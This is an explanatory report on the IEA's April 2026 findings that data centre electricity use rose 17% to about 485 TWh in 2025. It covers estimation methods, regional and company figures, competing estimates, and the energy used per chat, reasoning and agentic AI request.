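# The IEA on data centre electricity use in 2025: growth, bottlenecks and the search for power

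## What the IEA published and the terms needed to read it

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind websites, business software and artificial intelligence (AI), used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which hold large numbers of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, rose by 50%. Total global electricity demand rose by 3%. The International Energy Agency (IEA) published these figures on 16 April 2026 in a news release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and in the longer study behind it, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

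Data centres' electricity consumption rose by about 70 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, to 485 TWh. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household bills. Both numbers are estimates, because nobody meters the world's data centres as a group, and Spencer and colleagues describe the data on the sector as "patchy". Data centres still use only slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity, but the growth is notable partly because developers were short of grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and memory chips.

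### The agency, the authors and the reviewers

Governments created the IEA after the 1973 oil shock, as its executive director, Fatih Birol, recalled in remarks that appear in Down To Earth's *World Energy Outlook 2025*. The agency is based in Paris and now covers gas, coal, electricity, renewables and energy efficiency as well as oil. Its 32 member countries include the United States, Japan and most of western Europe. China, one of the two leading data centre markets along with the United States, is only an associate, as is India.

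Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh led the work on *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, under the direction of Laura Cozzi, who heads the IEA's directorate for sustainability, technology and outlooks. Vincent Jacamon was the lead author for the modelling of data centre demand. Other staff worked on the satellite analysis, the power plants at data centres and the effects on electricity prices. Economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, contributed analysis of how AI might affect productivity and economic growth.

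The acknowledgements list thirty outside reviewers. Several work for companies with a direct stake in the subject: Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run data centres; NVIDIA, which designs the chips; GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines; and Hitachi Energy, which makes transformers. Others work for electricity grid operators, including PJM Interconnection in the United States. The reviewers also include researchers who have spent years estimating how much electricity computing uses, such as Jonathan Koomey of Koomey Analytics and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

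The companies that commented on the drafts know things about their own equipment that outsiders can only infer, but they include firms whose sales or share prices depend on expectations of growth. The IEA publishes the reviewers' names and employers but not their comments, so readers cannot tell what any of them changed. The agency says the text gives the views of its own staff, the Secretariat, and not necessarily those of member governments. It does not guarantee that the text is complete or accurate, which is a standard legal precaution but also appropriate in a field where many of the inputs are private.

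### The publications in order

*Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA's first study on the subject, came out on 10 April 2025, the same date as The Star's article *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). It covers how much energy AI and its data centres need, how the energy sector could supply it, and how far AI could improve that sector. It also gives four projections of data centre electricity use. The IEA has used the central projection, the Base Case, as the reference point for much of its later writing.

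*Key Questions on Energy and AI* followed a year later. Three of its eleven questions are about how much electricity data centres will need, five are about how operators obtain it and how that affects markets and prices, and three are about AI's effects on the energy sector and the wider economy. Spencer and colleagues said they returned to the subject so soon because AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps had become common, supply chains had tightened, data centre designs were changing, and AI companies had disclosed more about how much energy individual tasks use.

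The numbers in the 2026 study come from different kinds of evidence, and some are firmer than others, which a reader may not realise when a news story reports them together. For the largest operators, Spencer and colleagues used company reports, although they had to derive Amazon's electricity use from figures on water. Their count of planned data centres comes from the research firm Omdia, and they used satellite images to check how many gas-fired projects at data centres had started construction. The figures for 2030 are projections.

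Both studies belong to the "World Energy Outlook Special Report" series, which is easily confused with the *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA's main annual report on the whole energy system. The IEA published the 2026 edition of the *Outlook* on 19 November 2026. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), data centres use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 in that edition's Stated Policies Scenario, slightly more than the 950 TWh the IEA projected in April.

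The agency also publishes separate reports on electricity in general. Its annual report, *Electricity 2026*, came out in February. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, the IEA projected that world electricity demand would grow by an average of 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030, about 50% faster than over the previous decade. The *Electricity Mid-Year Update* of 23 July 2026 updated the near-term part of that forecast. By the autumn of 2026 the IEA's website also carried a report called *Powering Artificial Intelligence*, filed under data centres and artificial intelligence.

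### Data centres against the world total

In its July update, the IEA expects global electricity demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (2026). Consumption would rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. That 2,100 TWh increase is more than four times what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

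If global electricity demand grew by 3% to reach 28,600 TWh, it rose by a little over 800 TWh in 2025, and the 70 TWh added by data centres made up about 8% of that increase. This estimate is rough because the 3% is rounded, and the rounding alone allows anything from 7% to 10%. It still supports the conclusions that data centres contributed far more to growth than their share of consumption would suggest, and that at least nine-tenths of the growth came from other uses, such as industry, transport and air conditioning.

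Supply is growing on a similar scale. Xinhua reports that the IEA expects solar output to rise by around 600 TWh in 2026 alone, more than all data centres use in a year. But data centres are large and tend to cluster, so a load that is minor globally can dominate one utility's plans.

### Power, energy and capacity

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up power and energy. Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used, and energy is the total over a period of time. Companies usually describe data centres and power plants by their power, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Statistics on annual consumption use terawatt-hours, a unit of energy.

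Average power multiplied by time gives energy. A year has 8,760 hours, so an average demand of 1 GW comes to 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. Few sites run at full capacity all year. A 1 GW data centre that averages 75% of its capacity uses about 6.6 TWh a year. The 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025, divided by 8,760 hours, is an average demand of about 55 GW.

The awkward part is the percentage. Two ratios describe how steadily and how fully a site runs, and they are easy to confuse:

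- **Capacity utilisation** is average demand divided by the nameplate or contracted capacity.
- **Load factor** is average demand divided by peak demand.

If an operator has a contract for 1 GW, its demand peaks at 0.8 GW and its average demand over the year is 0.6 GW, capacity utilisation is 60% (0.6/1) and the load factor is 75% (0.6/0.8). The difference matters particularly for data centres because operators install servers in stages and, as the IEA notes, often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. A new site can therefore have a very steady load and still leave much of its contracted capacity idle. Multiplying announced gigawatts by 8.76 to get terawatt-hours a year will overstate the electricity those sites use.

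### What a data centre contains

Servers do the computing in a data centre. They are computers without screens or keyboards, mounted in tall metal frames called racks. Other equipment stores data, and switches and cables link the machines to each other and to the outside world. Almost all the electricity this equipment draws turns into heat, so the building also needs cooling, either by fans and chilled air or by liquid that runs close to the chips. Transformers and switchgear bring in the power supply. In a power cut, batteries take over briefly until backup generators, often diesel, can start.

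Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. If the computing equipment draws 100 megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt) and cooling, lighting and electrical losses take another 30, the PUE is 1.3. A value of 1 would mean no overhead. PUE doesn't measure whether the servers do useful work, so a hall full of idle machines could have an excellent PUE. Overhead also makes announcements ambiguous, since a "1 GW data centre" may mean 1 GW for the computers or for the whole site.

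Data centres differ in who runs them and for whom. Some companies and public bodies run their own, usually called enterprise data centres. Colocation operators rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Hyperscale data centres are very large sites that the biggest technology companies run for their own services and cloud customers. In the IEA's figures, the hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. The IEA also tracks "neo-clouds", newer entrants such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Some statistics cover only certain types of data centre. Omdia's list of planned projects, for example, includes hyperscale and colocation sites but not enterprise ones.

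The label "AI-focused" applies across that division. It refers to a data centre with large numbers of servers built around accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI models depend on enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions, and an accelerator can perform far more of these at once than an ordinary processor can. Operators use accelerators both for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which a trained model answers requests. Because the category covers whole data centres, its electricity use does not exactly match that of AI. It includes ordinary computing in AI-focused data centres and leaves out AI models running in conventional ones.

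The largest physical difference is power density, the amount of power used in a given space. Accelerators working on the same task are packed close together partly because they have to exchange data constantly. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and expects a further fourfold rise by 2027, to 44 times the 2020 level. By then an advanced rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have a peak demand equal to that of 65 households. It could also weigh more than a pick-up truck and give off as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers.

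Because of this density, designers are moving towards distributing power inside AI data centres as high-voltage direct current, using techniques from electric cars and renewable energy. Demand is also less steady than in conventional data centres. It repeatedly swings by more than half the servers' rated capacity within a second, and operators are adding batteries to absorb the swings.

### How electricity reaches the site

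Most data centres take their electricity from the grid. A generator, such as a gas turbine, nuclear plant or wind farm, feeds a transformer that raises the voltage for the transmission network, the long-distance lines on tall pylons. Raising the voltage reduces the energy lost as heat in the lines, because the same power needs less current and the loss rises with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, the current falls to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth.

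Closer to customers, transformers in substations lower the voltage again. Homes and small businesses get their electricity from local distribution lines. A large data centre often has its own substation and may connect directly to the transmission network. On site, more transformers and power electronics reduce the voltage in stages and convert the grid's alternating current into the direct current that chips use.

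The connection is the point where the site joins the network. Grid operators have to match supply and demand from moment to moment, and they plan for the highest demand they expect. When a developer asks for a connection, the operator therefore studies whether the existing lines, transformers and power plants could serve the new load at its peak. If they could not, somebody has to build more. Meanwhile, the project waits in the connection queue, the operator's list of projects that have asked for a connection but do not yet have one.

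Some developers respond with onsite generation, meaning power plants at the data centre that supply it directly. Many also sign power purchase agreements (PPAs), which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from a particular generator. A PPA does not usually include a private line from the generator, so a company that buys the output of a distant wind farm still draws its electricity from the shared grid and needs a connection like any other customer.

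## How much electricity data centres used in 2025

Spencer and colleagues arrive at the estimate of 485 TWh by working out how many servers are running around the world, how much power each one draws, and how much more electricity the buildings need for cooling and other overheads. Company reports offer a partial check on the result. The method is sensible and well established, but it depends on several assumptions that outsiders can't easily test.

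### From shipments to a stock of servers

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed the approach over the past two decades. The approach starts with the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. The IEA takes its main shipment data from the market research firm IDC and compares it with data from Omdia, the chip industry analysts SemiAnalysis and the Borderstep Institute, a German research group. Shipments are a better starting point than announced projects because shipped servers have already been built and paid for.

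Some of the data for 2025 are forecasts, because IDC's series dates from 2024 and runs from 2019 to 2028. Omdia's data are more recent, but Spencer and colleagues do not show how much these changed the result, and their chart of total consumption marks 2025 as an estimate. They also describe the 17% growth as "in line with IEA projections". This agreement is only limited confirmation, because the projection and the estimate come from the same model and probably share some shipment forecasts.

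Estimating the number of working servers from annual shipments requires an assumption about when old servers retire. If servers last five years, the stock is the sum of the last five years' shipments. A sixth year of life would add a fifth to the stock if shipments were constant, but only 8% or 9% if they were growing by 30% a year, because the oldest machines would be a small part of the total. Rapid growth therefore makes the estimate less sensitive to retirement and more sensitive to errors in the latest shipment figures, which are also the least certain.

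Shipment data don't show whether a server is switched on. A server delivered before its site has power is counted in the stock but uses no electricity. Grid connections were scarce enough in 2025 that this may have raised the estimate slightly, although accelerators are so expensive that their owners have a strong incentive to get them running.

The model also includes storage drives and the network equipment that links machines inside a data centre. It leaves out the wider network that carries data to users, including mobile phone masts. Some estimates of the "digital sector" include that network, so they are not comparable with the IEA's.

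### From servers to electricity

A server uses power even when it has nothing to do. The IEA's formula for its average power is:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Utilisation here is the share of a server's computing capacity in use. For example, a server that draws 400 watts when idle and 1,000 watts at most would average 700 watts at 50% utilisation, or about 6,100 kilowatt-hours over a year. In a building with a PUE of 1.4, that rises to about 8,600 kilowatt-hours, or 8.6 TWh for a million such servers. Halving utilisation to 25% would cut the average to 550 watts, only about a fifth less, because the server would still draw its 400 watts of idle power.

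The maximum in this formula is the most power a server draws in operation, which can be well below the rating on its label. Spencer and colleagues note that the difference matters especially for accelerated servers. If a server is rated at 10 kilowatts but never draws more than 8, using the rating would overstate its maximum by a quarter.

For lifetimes, power draw, idle power and utilisation, the IEA relies largely on US estimates that Arman Shehabi and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory published in 2024, and it applies them worldwide. This may be reasonable for large cloud companies, which buy similar equipment everywhere, but it is harder to defend for a bank's server room in Brazil or a government data centre in India.

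The last step is to multiply the electricity used by servers, storage and network equipment by a PUE for each region and type of data centre, because hot places need more cooling and small sites tend to have more overhead than large ones. The tables below and the shares in the text use the annex to the April report, where the IEA gives 416 TWh for 2024. Elsewhere it rounds this to 415 TWh.

| Type of data centre | 2023 (TWh) | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | PUE in 2025 |
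|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 148 | 166 | 200 | 20% | 1.13 |
| Colocation and service provider | 112 | 144 | 170 | 18% | 1.49 |
| Enterprise | 100 | 106 | 115 | 8% | 1.89 |
| All | 360 | 416 | 485 | 17% | 1.38 |

Hyperscale sites accounted for about half of the 69 TWh increase in 2025. Electricity use had already grown by 56 TWh, or 16%, in 2024, so the growth rate rose slightly in 2025.

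Electricity use by computing equipment rose 19% in 2025, from 295 to 352 TWh. Data centres' total use grew more slowly because overheads fell relative to computing. If the average PUE had stayed at its 2024 level, data centres would have used about 11 TWh more.

Computing equipment at enterprise sites used only 61 TWh, but the IEA adds another 54 TWh for overhead, about two-fifths of all data centre overhead worldwide. This assumes a PUE of 1.89, higher than the 1.5 to 1.7 that Spencer and colleagues give for "older or enterprise-operated sites" in their chapter on efficiency. A PUE in that lower range would reduce the estimate for enterprise data centres by 11 to 24 TWh and the world total by 2% to 5%. The two sources may refer to different groups of sites, since the annex covers every region and the chapter does not specify which sites its range covers.

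Installed capacity was 114 GW in 2025, including cooling and other auxiliary equipment, according to the annex. Average demand was about 55 GW, or 48% of that capacity.

### Why the IEA's own figures differ

The April report gives the same figures with varying precision. Consumption grew from 416 to 485 TWh, an increase of 69 TWh, or 16.6%. The summary gives the growth as 17%, and one chapter gives it as "more than 15%". The report also describes the increase as "around 70 TWh" and the total as "almost 500 TWh".

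Data centres' share of world electricity is harder to reconcile. The IEA's April report puts it at "slightly more than 1.5%", but dividing 485 TWh by the 28,600 TWh of world consumption in its July update gives 1.7%. The result is also 1.7% using the IEA's February figure of 28,200 TWh for 2025, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

The lower percentage is probably data centres' share of all electricity generated, rather than consumed. Generation is larger than consumption because power plants use some of their own output and power lines lose some more. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar power produced nearly 2,700 TWh in 2025, over 8% of generation. That implies world generation of roughly 32,000 to 33,000 TWh, of which data centres used about 1.5%. The 1.7% figure is better for comparing data centres with other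 customers.

The two world electricity totals for 2025 differ by 400 TWh, almost as much as all data centres used. National or world statistics cannot confirm an estimate of data centres' electricity use, because even a large error in the estimate would be indistinguishable from ordinary revisions to those statistics.

### How much of the increase was AI

The annex does not list AI separately, but other figures in the April report allow an estimate. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their 2025 level, so they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025. If their use grew by 50% from 2024 to 2025, they used at most about 103 TWh in 2024, and the increase was at most about 52 TWh.

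If "more than three times" means three and a half times, for example, AI-focused data centres used about 133 TWh in 2025 and added 44 TWh. They probably accounted for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the sector's growth and roughly 30% of its total consumption. Electricity use by all other data centres combined grew by 5% to 8%, still faster than the 3% growth in world electricity demand.

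This is roughly consistent with the annex. Hyperscale and colocation sites, where most AI-focused capacity presumably is, added 60 TWh. If AI accounted for 44 to 52 TWh of that, conventional computing at those sites grew by 8 to 16 TWh, or about 4% to 7%. Enterprise data centres grew by 8%. It would be odd for companies' own server rooms to grow faster than conventional computing at hyperscale and colocation sites, so some AI-focused capacity may be in the enterprise category.

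None of these figures isolates the electricity used by AI itself, as opposed to AI-focused data centres. A direct estimate would require data on what the servers were doing, which shipment data do not include. Dividing the total by the number of AI requests would not work either, partly because the energy per request varies enormously between tasks.

### Where the growth happened

The United States accounted for 46% of data centre electricity use in 2025 and for 59% of the increase.

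| Region | 2023 (TWh) | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Change in 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 154 | 183 | 224 | +41 |
| China | 84 | 102 | 117 | +15 |
| Europe | 66 | 68 | 72 | +4 |
| Rest of Asia Pacific | 44 | 48 | 56 | +8 |
| All other countries | 12 | 15 | 16 | +1 |

Growth in US data centre electricity use rose from 19% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, while China's slowed from 21% to 15%. Europe's use grew by about 6%. Data centres in Africa, the Middle East, and Central and South America together used about 5 TWh, or 1% of the world total, so the very large projects announced in the Gulf had yet to show up in consumption.

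Data centres accounted for around half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review*. If their 41 TWh increase was half, total US demand rose by about 80 TWh, or about 2% of the somewhat more than 4,000 TWh the country uses a year. That is plausible, because the IEA reports growth of 1.6% for advanced economies as a group, with particularly strong growth in the United States.

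The figures are consistent, but the *Global Energy Review* is not a separate measurement. It gives the same 17% growth as the April study and almost certainly uses the same model. If that model puts too many servers in the United States, both the 41 TWh figure and the estimate of half the US increase are too high. Homes, industry and transport accounted for the rest of the US increase, and a cold winter also added to the country's energy demand.

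Data centres accounted for a much smaller share of the growth in electricity demand outside the United States. World demand grew by about 800 TWh, of which about 720 TWh was outside the United States, and data centres contributed 28 TWh of that, or about 4%. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main sources of growth globally, as Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reported. Electricity demand from electric vehicles rose by 38%, more than twice as fast as demand from data centres.

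The split by country is less reliable than the world total. Manufacturers know how many servers they have shipped, but a server sold to a company in one country can end up in another. Spencer and colleagues start with IDC's regional breakdown, then refine it with data on market revenues, databases of data centre projects and a 2016 World Bank index of how far each economy has adopted digital technology. These indicators probably give the right order of magnitude for the United States and China, because their markets are large and closely watched. For smaller countries, a single large site could make the estimate badly wrong.

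### What the companies report

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta used 110 TWh of electricity in 2024, about a quarter of the world total for data centres. This was about 18 TWh, or 20%, more than in 2023, and the increase made up a third of the sector's growth. The companies' figures are the main evidence in the April report that doesn't come from the shipment model.

No reported figures for 2025 were available when Spencer and colleagues wrote, so they could not compare the model with company totals, even for the largest operators. They could only observe that the biggest companies had been growing at a similar rate in 2024.

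Even for 2024 the comparison is indirect. In the model, hyperscale data centres used 166 TWh, up 12%, compared with 20% growth for the four companies. One reason for the gap could be that the companies' totals include servers in buildings they rent, which would count as colocation in the model. Hyperscale and colocation sites together grew by 19% in 2024, close to the companies' rate. The hyperscale category also includes very large sites that belong to other firms, so the two totals would not necessarily match.

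The 110 TWh includes an estimate for Amazon based on its water use. Such an estimate requires assuming a ratio of water to electricity. If Amazon's data centres used 10% less water per kilowatt-hour than assumed, their electricity use would be 11% higher than estimated. The ratio is also likely to vary between sites, because evaporative cooling uses more water and less electricity than other cooling systems.

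Few firms publish electricity use for each site. A company total can't be assigned to a particular grid, so it is of little help to a utility that needs to know how a new data centre will use power, or to a researcher checking the split by country. Site figures would also let researchers test the model's assumptions directly. They could calculate capacity utilisation and PUE from a site's installed capacity, the electricity used by its computing equipment and the building's total use, instead of taking them from US studies.

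Smaller operators leave a bigger gap in the data. The IEA estimates that enterprise data centres used 115 TWh, more than the four hyperscalers reported for 2024. These data centres belong to thousands of businesses and public bodies for which computing is a side activity, and they often share an electricity meter with an office or a hospital. Colocation companies can measure how much electricity their customers use, but may not know whether the machines are training an AI model or storing payroll records.

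Spencer and colleagues call for "more systematic energy consumption disclosures" from the technology industry. Companies have reasons to resist, since competitors can use a site's electricity use to work out how many accelerators it holds. Reporting to a regulator or statistical office that published only regional totals would address most of that concern, although regions with only one or two large sites would still be a problem.

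### Other estimates for the same year

The Berkeley laboratory supplied the IEA's method and many of the assumptions about how servers run, so the laboratory's work is not an independent check on the IEA's estimates. If the laboratory's estimates of utilisation are wrong, the IEA's are wrong in the same direction, and close agreement between the two would be unsurprising.

A lower estimate of 447 TWh for 2025 appeared in June 2026, in a report covered by IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026). It is 38 TWh, or 8%, below the IEA's estimate. The gap is more than half of the growth the IEA found for the year, but 8% is a modest difference for a sector that nobody measures directly. A slightly lower PUE for enterprise and colocation sites, or a narrower definition that left out small server rooms, would be enough to explain it.

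The International Data Center Authority (IDCA), a think tank, published a higher estimate in July. Like the IEA, it found growth of 17%, and it put data centres at nearly 2% of global electricity consumption, as Storrow reported in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (2026). If "nearly 2%" means at least 1.8%, and the IDCA used a world total similar to the IEA's, its estimate is between 515 and 570 TWh. If the IDCA calculated the share from electricity generation instead of consumption, the figure would be higher.

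The IDCA and the IEA differ most over individual countries:

| Country | IEA (TWh) | IDCA (TWh) | IDCA compared with IEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 224 | 256 | 14% higher |
| China | 117 | 74.4 | 36% lower |
| Both | 341 | 330 | 3% lower |

The combined totals for the two countries are almost the same, which suggests that the organisations disagree more about where the servers are than about how many there are. They may also define the sector differently. The IEA includes Hong Kong in its figure for China and counts enterprise data centres everywhere. An organisation that focused on large commercial sites could easily get a lower figure for a country where many businesses and public bodies run their own data centres.

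The difference matters for policy because the IDCA's figures put data centres at 6% of US electricity use, a level that its chief research officer, Roger Strukhoff, described to Storrow as a risky threshold for developers. Dividing the IEA's 224 TWh by the same national total gives a little over 5%. The gap is proportionally much larger for China. On the IDCA's figures, the United States uses more than three times as much electricity for data centres as China, compared with slightly less than twice as much on the IEA's.

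The growth rate is probably more reliable than any of these totals. If an organisation's PUE estimate is 5% too high in both years, its total is 5% too high but its growth rate is unaffected. Leaving out a group of data centres also has little effect on the growth rate, provided that the group grows at about the same pace as the rest. Errors that change from year to year can distort the growth rate. The most worrying possible source of such errors is the power draw of accelerated servers, because these made up a larger part of the stock in 2025 than in 2024. If the IEA has set their average power too high, it has overstated both the total and the growth.

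## Energy per AI task and why total use still rises

The IEA calculated its 2025 total by counting servers, which does not show what those servers were doing. Companies and researchers have also estimated how much electricity a single request to an AI model uses, in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for six minutes. An ordinary chatbot answer uses less than that, and the amount has been falling fast. Data centres' total consumption keeps rising anyway, and the published figures only partly explain why.

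### A single text prompt

The best documented figure comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They measured the energy used by the machines that ran Gemini, including idle spares, multiplied it by each site's PUE and divided by the number of prompts. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh, and the processors and memory alongside them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines and building overhead added about 0.02 Wh each. Counting only the accelerators at the most efficient tenth of data centres gave 0.10 Wh. These figures exclude training, users' devices and the network outside the data centre.

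The 0.24 Wh figure for Gemini is a median. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model in service, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. A few very demanding requests therefore hardly affect the result, as intended, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total consumption. If nine prompts use 0.24 Wh each and the tenth uses 10 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh and the mean is 1.2 Wh.

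A year earlier the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy, or roughly 8 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The IEA also credits hardware, but Google attributes the energy saving to software. The method may exaggerate how smooth this progress was. If Google moved most users to a smaller model, the median would drop at once, even though no model had become more efficient.

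OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He did not explain how the company had calculated the figure or whether it covered idle machines and cooling. It is slightly surprising that this average is so close to Google's median, since a few heavy queries should pull an average well above a median.

Researchers at Microsoft arrived at a similar number by calculation. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, used open models, which anyone can download, and published speed tests instead of data from Microsoft's own services. In simplified form, their equation is:

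energy per query = PUE × server power × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens per second

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A server that draws 7.9 kilowatts and produces 2,500 tokens a second across all its users spends 0.12 seconds on a 300-token answer. That takes 0.26 Wh, or 0.32 Wh with a PUE of 1.2. The researchers repeated the calculation for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE. The median was 0.34 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

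The IEA quotes that figure, but it is out of date. The version of the study that Oviedo and colleagues published in *Joule* gives a median of 0.31 Wh, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. No comparable figures have replaced those from Google and OpenAI, and *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) still quoted both in late October 2026. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a newer estimate of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Because this measure is broader, it doesn't show that prompts have become more demanding.

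### Reasoning and agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which can multiply the number of tokens it generates. An agent goes further by planning a task, using tools such as a web browser or code editor, and feeding the results back into the model, often many times.

The IEA's comparison of these tasks relies on AI Energy Score, a testing project led by Sasha Luccioni, one of the IEA's reviewers, and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce. The project runs open models on the same type of GPU and measures how much electricity the GPU uses for 1,000 prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that in tests of 40 models, those with reasoning used 30 times as much electricity on average as those without it. A smaller version of DeepSeek's R1 model used 50 Wh per 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 Wh with it on.

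The DeepSeek results, divided by 1,000, supply two of the five values in the IEA's chart:

| Task | GPU electricity (Wh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Text, medium-sized model | 0.05 | Test |
| Text, large model | 0.31 | Test |
| Agentic, without reasoning | 1.14 | Estimate |
| Reasoning | 7.6 | Test |
| Agentic with reasoning | 50 | Estimate |

Spencer and colleagues estimated the agentic values by assuming an agent that calls the DeepSeek model four to six times and scaling up the test results by the number of tokens. They describe the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, so the 50 Wh figure is only approximate.

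AI Energy Score's tests understate energy use in one way and overstate it in another. They count only the electricity used by the GPUs, whereas Google's full total was 1.7 times what its accelerators used. But they also run one prompt at a time, while a commercial service handles many together and spreads the energy across them. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that estimates based on test conditions like these are 4 to 20 times too high. They say this includes the IEA's own earlier estimate of about 1.25 Wh for a query to the open model Mixtral 8x22B, compared with 0.07 Wh by their method. All of them work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low numbers, but their results are close to those of ML.ENERGY, a separate benchmark that imitates commercial conditions.

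The chart's lowest value, 0.05 Wh per query, is also questionable. In an earlier AI Energy Score test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same number as the DeepSeek model, used 1.72 Wh per query, 34 times as much. The DeepSeek model probably gave very short answers with reasoning off. If so, the 150-fold increase with reasoning on is due as much to the low starting value as to reasoning itself.

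Outsiders can measure the energy use of open models directly. *From Prompts to Power* (2025), for example, reports more than 32,500 measurements on 155 model architectures. The most popular models run only on machines that their developers control, so outsiders have to estimate their energy use. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released estimates for these closed models, made by matching their performance to that of open models it had tested. For the same model, a typical agentic session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agentic session used over 100 times as much. For Gemini, the group had to start from Google's 2025 disclosure, so its work can't be used to measure how far Google's figure has moved since then.

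In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed his own logs from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that each prompt used around 150 Wh (range 60 to 290 Wh), about 600 times as much as a median chat prompt. The token counts are exact, but he had to assume the energy per token because Anthropic has not published it. Hausfather is also an unusually heavy user. His median session used about 600 Wh, compared with 41 Wh for a median Claude Code session in another estimate he cites.

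The estimates for agents differ partly because a "prompt", a "session" and a "task" are different amounts of work. In all of them, agents use tens or hundreds of times more energy than chat, so the average energy per request depends heavily on the share of requests that go to agents.

### Where the savings come from

The computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models has halved roughly every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, according to research that Spencer and colleagues cite. Much of the gain comes from using smaller models. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation, which Oviedo and colleagues report has cut energy use by a factor of 5 to 10. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a small part of its network for each token. Operators can also send easy questions to a small model and keep the large one for hard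 questions.

Batching, in which an accelerator works on several answers at once, reduces the energy used per answer. To produce a token, the accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes about the same energy for one user as for several. In a batch of 30 answers, each reading serves all 30. Larger batches save more energy per answer but can make users wait longer.

Caching stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the model doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for every new word. This saves agents a lot of computation, because they go back over their instructions and earlier results at every step. About 96% of the tokens in Hausfather's logs were cached. He assumed that each cached token took a tenth as much energy as a new one, because Anthropic charges a tenth as much for it.

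Lower-precision arithmetic saves energy by storing numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data that has to move between memory and processor, and on NVIDIA's H100 chips it raises output by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. Too little precision makes the answers worse. Oviedo and colleagues think better models, software and hardware could together cut energy per query by another factor of 8 to 20. They don't multiply the largest possible savings together, because some of the techniques overlap.

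Chips improve more slowly than software. The IEA estimates that performance per watt has risen 30% to 40% a year over the past decade, doubling every two to two and a half years. Over nine years, that is a factor of 11 to 21. The Climate Brink gives a factor of 150 since 2016, probably because it uses newer chips' speed on their fastest, lowest-precision calculations. Both figures may be right, but combining the 150-fold gain with a separate saving from lower precision would count part of the gain twice.

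The remaining source of savings is the building. Suppose the computing equipment uses 100 units of electricity. At a PUE of 1.6 the whole site uses 160 units, and at 1.2 it uses 120. Lowering the PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 therefore saves a quarter of the total and cuts overhead by two-thirds, from 60 units to 20. A company can make this saving only once. At the 1.13 that the IEA estimates for hyperscale sites, removing all the remaining overhead would save less than 12%. Cooling systems are also hard to replace after construction, so older buildings will keep their high PUEs for years.

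Greater efficiency at a given level of ability doesn't guarantee that the models people use need less energy. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* found no meaningful relationship between a closed model's release date and its estimated energy use. It compares all models at the same number of tokens, so longer answers from newer models don't explain the result. Developers appear to have used much of the efficiency gain to make models more capable. The choice of model, however, could change the energy used for the same task by a factor of more than 30.

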